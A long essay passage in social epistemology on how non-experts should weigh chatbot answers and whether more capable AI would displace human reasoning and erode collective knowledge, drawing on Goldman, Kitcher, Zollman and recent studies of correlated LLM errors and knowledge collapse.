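Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot check it and exoteric if she can. For a patient, "this tablet widens small arteries" is esoteric, but "the leaflet lists swollen ankles as a side effect" is exoteric, because she can read the leaflet. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so she can rarely follow one to its conclusion. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick and smooth replies, since a practised debater can produce them without knowing much.

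Speed and fluency are even weaker evidence of a chatbot's reliability, because nearly all chatbots have both. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without internet search. The written answers' scores for relevance to the question and for correctness were negatively correlated (−0.46), so an answer that seemed to address the question well was, if anything, a slightly bad sign. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones, and the rest were the wrong rules or did not exist.

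A non-expert can at least check a citation, since anyone with an internet connection can look up whether a law exists. The woman can also give each chatbot the other's answer and ask for objections for as long as she likes, which a juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot do. So arguments are still useful evidence when the sources are chatbots, if she looks for statements she can check and ignores how well the arguments are worded.

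### Agreement

A non-expert who gets conflicting answers from two chatbots might ask a third and go with the majority. Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes shows how this can go wrong. A thousand followers who agree with the guru are no better evidence than the guru alone.

He showed this with Bayes' theorem. When one expert affirms a claim, the novice should multiply her odds on it by how likely he would be to affirm it if it were true, divided by how likely he would be to affirm it if it were false. When a second expert agrees, she should multiply again by

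P(second affirms | first affirms, claim true) ÷ P(second affirms | first affirms, claim false).

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A second expert's agreement is evidence only to the extent that he might have caught the first expert's mistake, either by investigating separately or by critically examining the first expert's reasons.

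Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do seem able to add something if they chose their guru carefully. If a thousand sensible people independently picked the same guru, their choice is evidence that he is good. But once the novice has taken that into account, she learns nothing more from hearing them repeat what he said.

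Chatbots from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

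Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong answers tempt everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models in their sample of 38. Pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would explain. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most in structure, so agreement between some pairs of models is better evidence than agreement between others.

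*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have that correlation, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The second model's agreement therefore raises the chance that the first is right from 92% to only about 95%, whereas with independent errors it would rise to over 99%.

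These figures may exaggerate the problem. If the answer key is wrong on a few questions, accurate models will all be marked wrong on them. Hossain and colleagues checked for this with weaker models and found little effect, but such errors matter more for models that make few mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that failures were positively correlated across models from six companies under two grading methods, but the size of the correlation depended heavily on the method.

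A panel of nine models from seven families gives a sense of how little large numbers help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula for converting *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation).

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 have about 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question. That comparison probably favors people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said.

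Asking one model the same question again helps even less. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, the best models gave the same few wrong answers in all five attempts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked an older OpenAI model hard science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

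Agreement among AI systems is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of systems suggests. The woman would do better to get her second opinion from a different kind of source, such as a doctor who can press on her ankles. But that source also has to be good. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors, yet on one test a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models alone were right 93.3% of the time.

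### Appraisals and interests

A patient can rely on a doctor's licence because people who know medicine have tested the doctor. AI systems take far more exams than any doctor, and the results are often public. But an exam tests only a sample of what a professional has to do. Exams work for people because someone who has learned enough to pass has usually learned much of the rest, which may not be true of a machine. On Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the models that did best on one also did best on the other. The multiple-choice test was therefore a good way to choose a model, but it didn't show how far to trust that model's answers.

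AI systems can also appraise one another, but they face the same difficulty. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, that model overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underrated more accurate ones because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Such a model would be little use for finding a source much better than itself.

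To illustrate how financial interests can bias experts, Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no financial interests of its own, but its maker might have a contract with a drug company. Goldman was more concerned about biases shared by a whole field, because a novice who consults several experts will hear the same thing from all of them. A bias in a popular chatbot would be similar, since it could affect millions of users, and comparing their identical answers would not reveal it.

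A chatbot is easier to test for bias than a doctor is. A researcher can ask it the same question ten thousand times, changing only the drug's brand name, which would be impractical with a doctor. Evidence about a chatbot's bias is therefore stronger for people who run such tests or read the results than for a patient who sees only her own conversation.

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that she can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't have answered the questions herself, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day, anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can tell that it starts again after the mechanic replaces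 a part. The mechanic probably didn't succeed by luck, since there were so many parts to choose from.

A track record is much stronger evidence for AI than for human experts. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and nobody has kept count for most doctors. But a single AI system can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, and everyone then uses the same system that passed the test.

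An AI system's track record is a guide to that system only until the company replaces it. Forecasting shows how quickly a record can go out of date. In June 2025 the forecasting platform Metaculus headlined its results "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", and that October it used the milder "Pros Maintain Clear Lead". In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. That was a different test, but someone who had sensibly preferred human forecasters in 2025 would have had much less reason to prefer them a year later. New versions can also get worse at particular tasks, so an old record can lead people to trust a system too much as well as too little.

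### Cognitive islands

Non-experts can judge a source by its track record only on questions whose answers eventually become known. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen sorts fields by whether outsiders can test the people in them. Anyone can test an axe-thrower by pointing to a target. People without training can't tell good particle physics from bad, but they can see that nuclear reactors work. Since nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, this gives outsiders an indirect reason to trust the physicists. A cognitive island is a field that has no test outsiders can use and no link to another field that has one, so only experts can recognise other experts in it. Nguyen's likeliest candidates are morality and aesthetics.

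He also lists number theory among the fields whose results outsiders cannot judge, and admits that he couldn't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Proof checkers have partly changed this. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A person who understands none of the steps can see whether the program accepts the proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Someone with training still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what people think it means. But that statement may be only a few lines long, even when the proof runs to many thousands.

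It is hard to tell who judges research proposals well, because years may pass before anyone knows which of two projects was the better idea. Suppose researchers instead show an AI system 100 pairs of proposals and count how often it prefers the one that experts preferred. A system that guessed would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a score of 55% would be little evidence that it could judge proposals.

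A larger test would still measure only agreement with experts, because nobody yet knows which proposals deserved to win. A system with far better judgement than the experts would often disagree with them and score low, as would a system with poor judgement, so the researchers could not tell the two apart by their scores.

Nguyen thinks people on cognitive islands can still find evidence of who knows more than they do. He describes an academic adviser who keeps raising arguments against his student's views. The student usually comes to see that these arguments are better than his own, which is a good reason to think the adviser knows more. But this works only if the student's judgement is already fairly sound. Someone with bad judgement will be impressed by bad arguments and choose advisers who make his judgement worse, even if he is careful and honest. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber.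 Chatbots seem likely to make it more common, because they can argue persuasively for almost anything, and the student's only evidence that a source knows more is that it persuaded him.

### Outrageous claims

Suppose that a source with an excellent record says something that seems absurd. A person thinks that only 1 in 10,000 claims of this sort is true. The source affirms nearly every true claim that anyone puts to it, but it also wrongly affirms 1 false claim in 1,000. Out of 10,000 such claims:

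- one is true, and the source affirms it;
- 9,999 are false, and the source affirms about ten of them.

Only about one in eleven of the claims the source affirms is true, so the non-expert's belief in the claim should rise from 0.01% to about 9%. She should still think the source is probably wrong. If a second source with the same error rate also affirmed the claim, and its errors were independent of the first one's, her belief should rise to about 99%. If the second source repeated half of the first one's mistakes, her belief should rise only to about 17%.

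This error rate is easy to confuse with the share of a source's past assertions that were false. Suppose 99.9% of a source's assertions were true. If that rate also held for its strangest assertions, she should be 99.9% sure of this one. But most assertions in any record are ordinary, so a source could be right 99.9% of the time overall and still be wrong about most of the strange ones. She would need to know how often it had been right about strange claims.

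When a claim sounds absurd, that is normally a useful warning that it may be false. Suppose that 1% of a doctor's statements are false, and that 20% of her false statements but only 0.1% of her true ones sound absurd to her patients. Out of 100,000 statements, 299 will sound absurd, and 200 of those, or about two-thirds, will be false.

Now suppose a system is also wrong 1% of the time but has discovered a great deal that nobody else knows, so that a tenth of its true statements sound absurd. Out of 100,000 statements, 200 will again sound absurd and be false, but 9,900 will sound absurd and be true. An absurd-sounding statement from this system is therefore wrong only about 2% of the time. A patient who questions whatever sounds absurd will still catch the same false statements, but will now also question thousands of true ones.

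The 9% above also depends on the person's own estimate of 1 in 10,000, which she formed in a world where human beings made the discoveries. If claims that seem that unlikely to her are true one time in a hundred, she should be about 91% sure of this one. Someone who expects a superintelligence to overturn much of what people believe has a reason to distrust her own low estimates, and it is a good reason if her expectation is correct.

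But people can reason like this about a system that is wrong. Some participants in the medical study decided that a model whose explanations contradicted known facts must know something they didn't. Grundmann's patient could refuse 4,000 pills an hour because he would have heard of such a treatment if it existed. If an AI system had invented the treatment last week, he wouldn't have heard of it. He would need other evidence. For instance, he could ask what he should notice within a few days if the system is right. That would turn part of an esoteric claim into an exoteric one. If he could never observe any consequences of the claim, he can rely only on the source's record on other questions.

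### Prescribing in stages

People can also extend deference gradually, as a source builds a track record. Suppose regulators let a company's AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical ones. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

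Acne would be a sensible place to start, because patients can see whether their skin has improved and an unsuitable cream is unlikely to do lasting harm. However, if the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, we can be 95% confident only that the system makes them in fewer than about 3% of similar cases. After 500 patients with no serious mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne cream but would be too high for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

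The value of the record also depends on the physician. If she approves whatever the system suggests, she is in the position of the guru's follower, and 100 approvals show very little. She checks the system better if she decides what she would prescribe before seeing its choice. The weekly sample matters because the company may update the system or the patients may change, and a record from the first 500 would not reveal either change.

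### Handing over the choice of source

The woman has to reason to choose sensibly between two chatbots. She must find the statements she can check, ask whether a third opinion is independent, consider who profits from the answer, and notice when a track record is out of date. Delegational autonomy is choosing, for one's own reasons, whom to trust, and a person could have a lot of it while deferring on every medical question she asks.

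She could also ask an AI system which source to trust. She learns almost nothing by asking the first chatbot whether she should trust it, because an unreliable chatbot would be about as likely to say yes as a reliable one. In Goldman's terms, the ratio is close to 1. Asking a second system avoids this circularity, but she then needs a reason to trust that system. She can ask a third system about the second, and so on, but if her only evidence for each system is another system's endorsement, she has no more reason to trust the last one than she had to trust the first.

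Nguyen considers taking one's own judgement out of the process by letting everyone influence one's beliefs, without filtering sources. He reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this led people towards the truth only if confident people were more often right. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs. This approach would work badly with chatbots that sound equally sure of everything.

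A non-expert who relies on one source to choose another can avoid circular reasoning if she can eventually check some results for herself. Suppose she uses a service that picks the best source for each question. Once a year, she reviews a few dozen of its picks where the answer is now known, such as whether the swelling went down, the boiler repair lasted, or the storm came. The service didn't influence those outcomes, so its record is evidence of how well it chooses. If the record is good, she has good reason to let the service do nearly all the work of choosing sources.

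That leaves her with perhaps an hour of reasoning a year. Avoiding circularity therefore requires some human judgement, but not necessarily much. The hour also covers only questions whose answers eventually become known. If she asks the service whom to trust about which research to fund, or about what makes a painting good, she may never have any results to check. She would have to judge the advice by whether it seemed wise to her, which would be a poor test if she had long since stopped thinking about such questions.

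## The division of cognitive labour when one source is better at everything

A community whose members all take every answer from the most reliable source they can find may not learn the most it could, even though this may well give each member the truest beliefs she could have. Inquiry involves a division of cognitive labour, in which many people work on different things and rely on one another's results. Philosophers of science have found cases where inquiry goes better if some people don't act on the best available advice.

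### Two methods for one molecule

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the X-rays, so they all use them, and none of them has found the structure yet.

The chemists have overlooked diminishing returns. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success when n people use it is p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up:

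| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 79% |
| 0 | 20 | 29% |

The twentieth chemist on X-rays adds about a quarter of a percentage point, while the first to build models adds more than five points. The best split puts (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k people on the better method, where N is the total number of people. That comes to 11.7 here, so 12 chemists should use X-rays and eight should build models, even though all 20 regard models as less promising.

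If each chemist asks an adviser which method is more likely to work, all 20 will correctly be told "X-rays". Premise 2 of the argument for displacement, that it is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable, therefore doesn't determine what a community should investigate. A chemist can believe that X-rays are more likely to work and still build models. Kitcher's historical example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher was willing to grant that du Toit was being irrational, but thought geology benefited from his persistence.

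None of this counts against having one excellent source. A community needs to try a variety of approaches, but people don't have to be the ones who supply that variety. Kitcher illustrated his problem with a philosopher-monarch who judges the merits of theories without error and has complete control over the scientists. A superintelligence could fill that role. It could tell eight of the chemists to build models, or it could run 20 copies of itself and leave the chemists out.

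### Working for the prize

Competition can spread human scientists across methods without a monarch to assign them. Kitcher supposed that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 2.9% chance of winning. A chemist who tries model-building instead has a 5.4% chance, so she switches, and others follow until five are building models and nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 76%, close to the best possible, even though none of the chemists was trying to help the community.

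Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why science gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that the rule allocates effort well where a second success adds little, even if it seems harsh on a runner-up who was a week behind.

Both results are fragile. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a University of Pennsylvania project page with almost the same title as Kitcher's article, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions in these models qualitatively changes their behaviour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, which is a serious problem if many first discoveries are wrong.

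The prize also motivates only people who have some chance of winning it. If an AI system could try both methods overnight, the community would still have its molecule, but no chemist would gain by switching methods or by working on the molecule at all. A chemist might carry on out of curiosity, but without one of the main reasons scientists have for thinking hard about a problem.

### When less communication helps

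Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* opens with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment that everyone understands and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment she favours, so only two of them test the new one. Both get discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

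If all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and they learn nothing about it from working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this happening is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, she would still have put the new treatment's chances at about 56% and run another trial.

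Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results reached the truth more often than groups in which everyone saw everything, but they took much longer. Adding one researcher whose results everybody saw (earlier economists called this a "royal family") also made a group less reliable. An AI system that everyone consults looks rather like that researcher. But when Zollman compared all possible networks of up to six people, he found that having more connections made groups less reliable, and that having one person at the centre had no separate effect. A central source is a danger in this model because it leads everyone to give up on the same option at the same time.

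People who defer can also hide what they know. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews work on information cascades, where this happens. For example, a bag contains marbles that are either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. People take turns to draw one marble in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. If the first two say red, the third does best to say red even if she drew blue, because the evidence is then two to one. The same is true for everyone after her. If the bag is mostly blue, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people both draw red, and then a thousand people will give the wrong answer based on two marbles, even though each made the best guess she could. Someone who always announced the colour she drew would be wrong more often but would help everyone after her, and some people in experiments do this.

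An AI system could avoid a cascade by asking everyone what they observed. The danger is greater when people accept its answer and don't report an observation that would have changed it. How much this matters also depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman's review finds that variety helps groups with difficult problems but does little for easy ones, which individuals can solve alone. A far more capable system would make many of today's difficult problems easy, so a community would need stubborn people for fewer questions.

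### Deference in one direction

Human experts defer to one another. Suppose a town has 50 fields of knowledge and one specialist in each. The cardiologist defers to somebody else in 49 fields, and everybody else defers to her in cardiology. If a system becomes better than all 50 specialists, she will defer in 50 fields instead of 49. By that count she will lose very little independence, but other people will no longer rely on her in any field.

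Other people's reliance on the cardiologist gave her a reason to keep thinking about hearts, since patients needed the results, and brought her questions she wouldn't have asked herself. It also helped her judge the other 49 specialists, because a cardiologist who knows how much she simplifies for patients will suspect that her accountant simplifies for her. Hardwig's physicists depended on one another too, each supplying part of what the rest needed.

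Jäger's labels "universal", "ultimate" and "unique" help to separate the new features of such a system. A universal authority for someone is better placed than she is in every field. An ultimate authority has nobody it ought to defer to. A unique authority has no equally good rival.

Parents are close to being universal authorities for a four-year-old, yet she reasons all day long, so having a universal authority doesn't by itself stop anyone from thinking. But her parents aren't ultimate authorities, because they take her to a doctor when they don't know enough themselves. They aren't a single authority either, since there are usually two of them and they sometimes disagree. They also expect her to know things one day that they don't, and they often make her work out answers they could have told her. A system built to be as helpful as possible might just give her the answers.

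If a system were also an ultimate authority, specialists would no longer be needed to correct it, although they might still catch an occasional error. If it were unique, people would also be unable to compare it with an equally good source. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, give one reason to avoid relying on a single system. In their model, AI systems pool what a population has learned. Systems that specialise in a place or topic reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. That result concerns systems that collect information from people, so it may not hold for one that makes its own discoveries.

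### Comparative advantage

People could still have useful work to do even if a system were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour the system can write 100 proofs or review 100, while a mathematician can write one or review four. The system gives up one proof for each review it does, while she gives up only a quarter of a proof. Economists would say that she has a comparative advantage in reviewing, even though the system reviews 25 times as fast.

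If every proof needs one review, the system can finish 50 reviewed proofs an hour on its own. If she writes a proof, they can average 50.5 an hour, and if she reviews instead, they can finish 52. So while the system's time is scarce, she should spend hers reviewing. Her job would still involve reasoning, although she would no longer write proofs.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much her help is worth. The four reviews she does in an hour save the system 2.4 minutes. If an hour of its time costs $100, an hour of hers is worth at most $4. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of the system's time fell at that rate, her hour would be worth about 31 cents after one year and 2 cents after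 two. She would still have a comparative advantage in reviewing, but it wouldn't earn her enough to live on.

Even those figures assume that involving her takes none of the system's time. The system can review a proof in 36 seconds, so if it needs a minute to write the proof out in a form she can follow, asking for her help takes longer than reviewing the proof without her.

A defender of the argument can reply that AI may remain scarce even as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of ability, but the hardest work may need the newest and most expensive systems, and people may find new uses for AI as fast as its price falls. Noahpinion, Noah Smith's economics newsletter, gives a reason to doubt that this scarcity would protect human reasoners for long. Anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more AI agents, whereas the number of human minds depends on the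 birth rate.

Some of her work might keep its value however cheap AI became. The arithmetic treats her reviews and the system's as the same product, but they differ if she notices mistakes that the system makes in writing proofs and misses in checking them. A reviewer far behind the system would notice few. Noahpinion adds that people will still have to tell AI what mathematics they want and why, and that mathematicians will be needed if anyone cares about understanding the results. Those reasons depend on what people want, so falling costs don't undermine them. Even if her reviews are worth nothing, she may still enjoy doing them, and if she has some other income, she will have more time to think about whatever she likes.

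### Models of knowledge collapse

A society could get excellent answers on demand and still know less and less. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. The paper attributes this narrowing to AI systems that both return a limited range of views and are becoming easier to use than alternatives such as libraries.

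AI can narrow the range of information online even if people write everything themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and writes an article about them. When a chatbot later searches the web for the best films, it finds her article and repeats the list. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, because she wrote it. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar narrowing, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

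Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a different danger, that people will stop producing knowledge. Their main assumptions are:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
2. A person who works to understand her own case also adds a little to general knowledge. Other people get nearly all the benefit of that, so it gives her no reason to make the effort.
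3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
4. The AI system gives advice about particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge.

Better advice leaves people with less reason to work things out, so they contribute less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, understanding one's own case is less useful, so people make even less effort. The next period's stock of general knowledge is

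1 ÷ (1 ÷ (current stock + new contributions) + change in the world).

Suppose the change in the world is 1 and the stock is 0.5. Contributions of 0.5 will keep the stock at 0.5. If people then get good AI advice and contribute only 0.3, the stock falls to 0.44. It would settle at about 0.42 if contributions stayed at 0.3, but they will fall further because a smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile.

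Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning benefits them less. Acemoglu and his co-authors find that a trap exists only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, which means a 10% fall in the benefit from learning would make people cut their effort by about a third or more. In that case, a society whose general knowledge falls below a certain level goes on to lose all of it, and if the AI is accurate enough, every society does. At elasticities below 4, better AI advice still lowers general knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

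In both cases people are best off with moderately accurate AI. When the elasticity is above 4 and the community is very large, the best level of accuracy is more than 80% of the level at which collapse becomes inevitable, so a regulator aiming for it would be fairly close to causing collapse. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre at MIT, describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

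### Would knowledge really collapse?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. The best evidence they cite for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have continued to do so in private chats that researchers can't see. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems, which could add to public knowledge.

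Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical, including in what they enjoy, and that its generations never overlap. This matters because a few enthusiasts would be enough to prevent a total collapse. In the example above, if enthusiasts contributed 0.1 however capable the AI was, the stock would never settle below about 0.27. The Stone Center's summary similarly allows that compulsory professional training would keep knowledge from disappearing, though not from eroding. That protection weakens if fewer students enter the professions.

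The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is least plausible for a system that is better at everything. Noahpinion reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years. When Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar extend their model to include AI-generated knowledge, they find that general knowledge never falls to zero, but that AI advice can still erode it unless AI is a perfect substitute for human effort. A superintelligence might come close to being a perfect substitute.

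Advice probably also has some value to people who lack general knowledge. A doctor needs general medical knowledge as well as the patient's symptoms to choose a treatment, but the patient can recover by taking the right tablet without knowing anything about bacteria. If a system combines general knowledge with the facts of the case and gives people a finished answer, they can decide well while knowing very little. So the model gives good reason to expect people to know less, but much weaker reason to expect them to make worse decisions as a result.

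People who relied on a more capable AI for their reasoning would have little knowledge of their own to fall back on if it began to fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy an AI system that itself learns from the population. Copying takes little effort, but it makes the population no better off in the long run, because fewer people check whether the world has changed. The population does benefit if people go back to learning for themselves whenever a copied answer fails, which requires them to be able to notice the failure and still know how to learn.

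Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that pooling human knowledge more widely always helps, whereas Zollman finds that sharing results can make a group less reliable. The models differ in how people get new evidence. In Zollman's, researchers test only the treatment they believe in, so bad results can stop them from learning more about it. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's, effort always yields information about general knowledge, and sharing encourages more effort. Publishing everything therefore seems wise where people will keep investigating anyway, but riskier where a few early failures could end a line of research.

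### When institutions stop asking

People could also lose their part in decisions without choosing to defer. Suppose two insurers use the same AI system to assess claims. At one, an experienced assessor reads every recommendation and can overrule it, which takes a day and adds $40 to the cost of each claim. She overrules one in 200, and is right in about half of those cases. The other insurer pays within a minute. Customers move to the faster and cheaper firm, and the first has to drop its assessor or close, even though nobody at either firm thought that people should stop reasoning about claims.

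In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures like this could remove people from most of the economy, government and culture, even if AI improved only gradually and no system tried to seize power. They think institutions have served human interests largely because those institutions needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, but if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care what they think. Voters could try to stop this through the law, but the companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

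The prediction that AI will displace human reasoning could also come true in another way. Premise 3 was that people will defer to more reliable systems, but the assessor stopped reasoning about claims without ever deferring to one, because nobody wanted her conclusions any more. Most people do much of their hardest thinking at work, for someone who needs the result, so losing those occasions to think could matter more than any change in how they use chatbots at home.

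One objection is that competition removes people only where the rules allow it. If the law required every insurer to employ a human assessor, no insurer would lose customers by having one. Some institutions, such as courts, have no competitors, so a court that uses a jury doesn't lose business to a faster one. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a country with such rules still competes with countries that lack them, and that companies will lobby against the rules. But companies often lobby against regulations and lose, so whether this reply succeeds depends on how much political power people keep during the change.

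*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because AI companies need customers with money, as well as working courts and electricity grids. If millions of people lost their incomes and influence, the resulting turmoil might slow the progress that was displacing them.

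People may keep thinking for themselves even when no institution consults them. For most of history, rulers didn't ask peasants for their judgement, but peasants still had to work out when to sow and how much grain to keep for the winter, because they had nobody better to ask. People who lost their say in institutions and had a cheap, excellent adviser for their private questions would have neither public decisions nor private ones as a reason to think.

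## Understanding, and why being told the answer does not supply it

Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together and why its claims are true, as well as knowing that they are true. A woman who spends an hour a year checking her sources could have true beliefs about boilers, storms and swollen ankles without seeing why any of them was true. The argument for displacement is about getting right answers, so it may not apply to someone who also wants to understand those answers.

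### The triangle on the globe

Locke's man took it on trust that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. The proof uses a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angle between this line and the triangle's left side equals the angle at the left end of the base, and the same is true on the right. The three angles therefore fit side by side along a straight line, which makes 180 degrees.

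Suppose a friend then shows the man a triangle on a globe, with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. All three angles are right angles, so they add up to 270 degrees. If the man only knows the theorem, he may think she measured the angles wrong. If he followed the proof, he can see that it depends on a line that never meets the base. A globe has no such line, because the straightest possible lines on it always cross.

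His friend could tell him this, but then he would only know one more fact. He could also accept every step of a twenty-step proof on her word, including that each follows from the one before. He would then believe everything she could say about the proof but still be unable to follow it, because he has to see for himself how one step leads to the next. This is why testimony passes on knowledge more easily than understanding.

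Jäger notes that many philosophers accept some difference of this kind, but that Boyd, Malfatti and Hazlett argue against it. Everyday cases support these three. If a woman arrives late and explains that a lorry had blocked the bridge, her friend understands at once why she is late. Boyd calls this "easy" understanding. It is easy because the friend already knew about lorries and bridges and lacked only one fact. Similarly, a man who knows about parallel lines may need only the hint to draw one through the top corner.

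It seems that people can gain understanding from testimony when they already have most of what they need, and that this gets harder the more they are missing. Whether to call this the transmission of understanding matters little to the question of whether AI would displace human reasoning, because the listener always has to fit what she hears into what she knows. When the explanation is long, that takes a good deal of reasoning.

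A speaker may not need to understand an explanation for a listener to learn from it. A boy could read his sister a proof over the phone from a textbook he can't follow, and she might understand it perfectly. Doubts about whether AI systems understand their own explanations are therefore not a reason to think that people can't learn from them.

### Socratic authority

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy suggests doubling the sides. Socrates gets him to work out that this makes sixteen square feet, when he needs eight. The boy tries sides of three feet and gets nine. Once he admits that he doesn't know, Socrates puts four of the original squares together, draws a diagonal across each, and asks about the tilted square that the diagonals form. The boy sees that it covers half of each of the four squares,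 which makes eight square feet.

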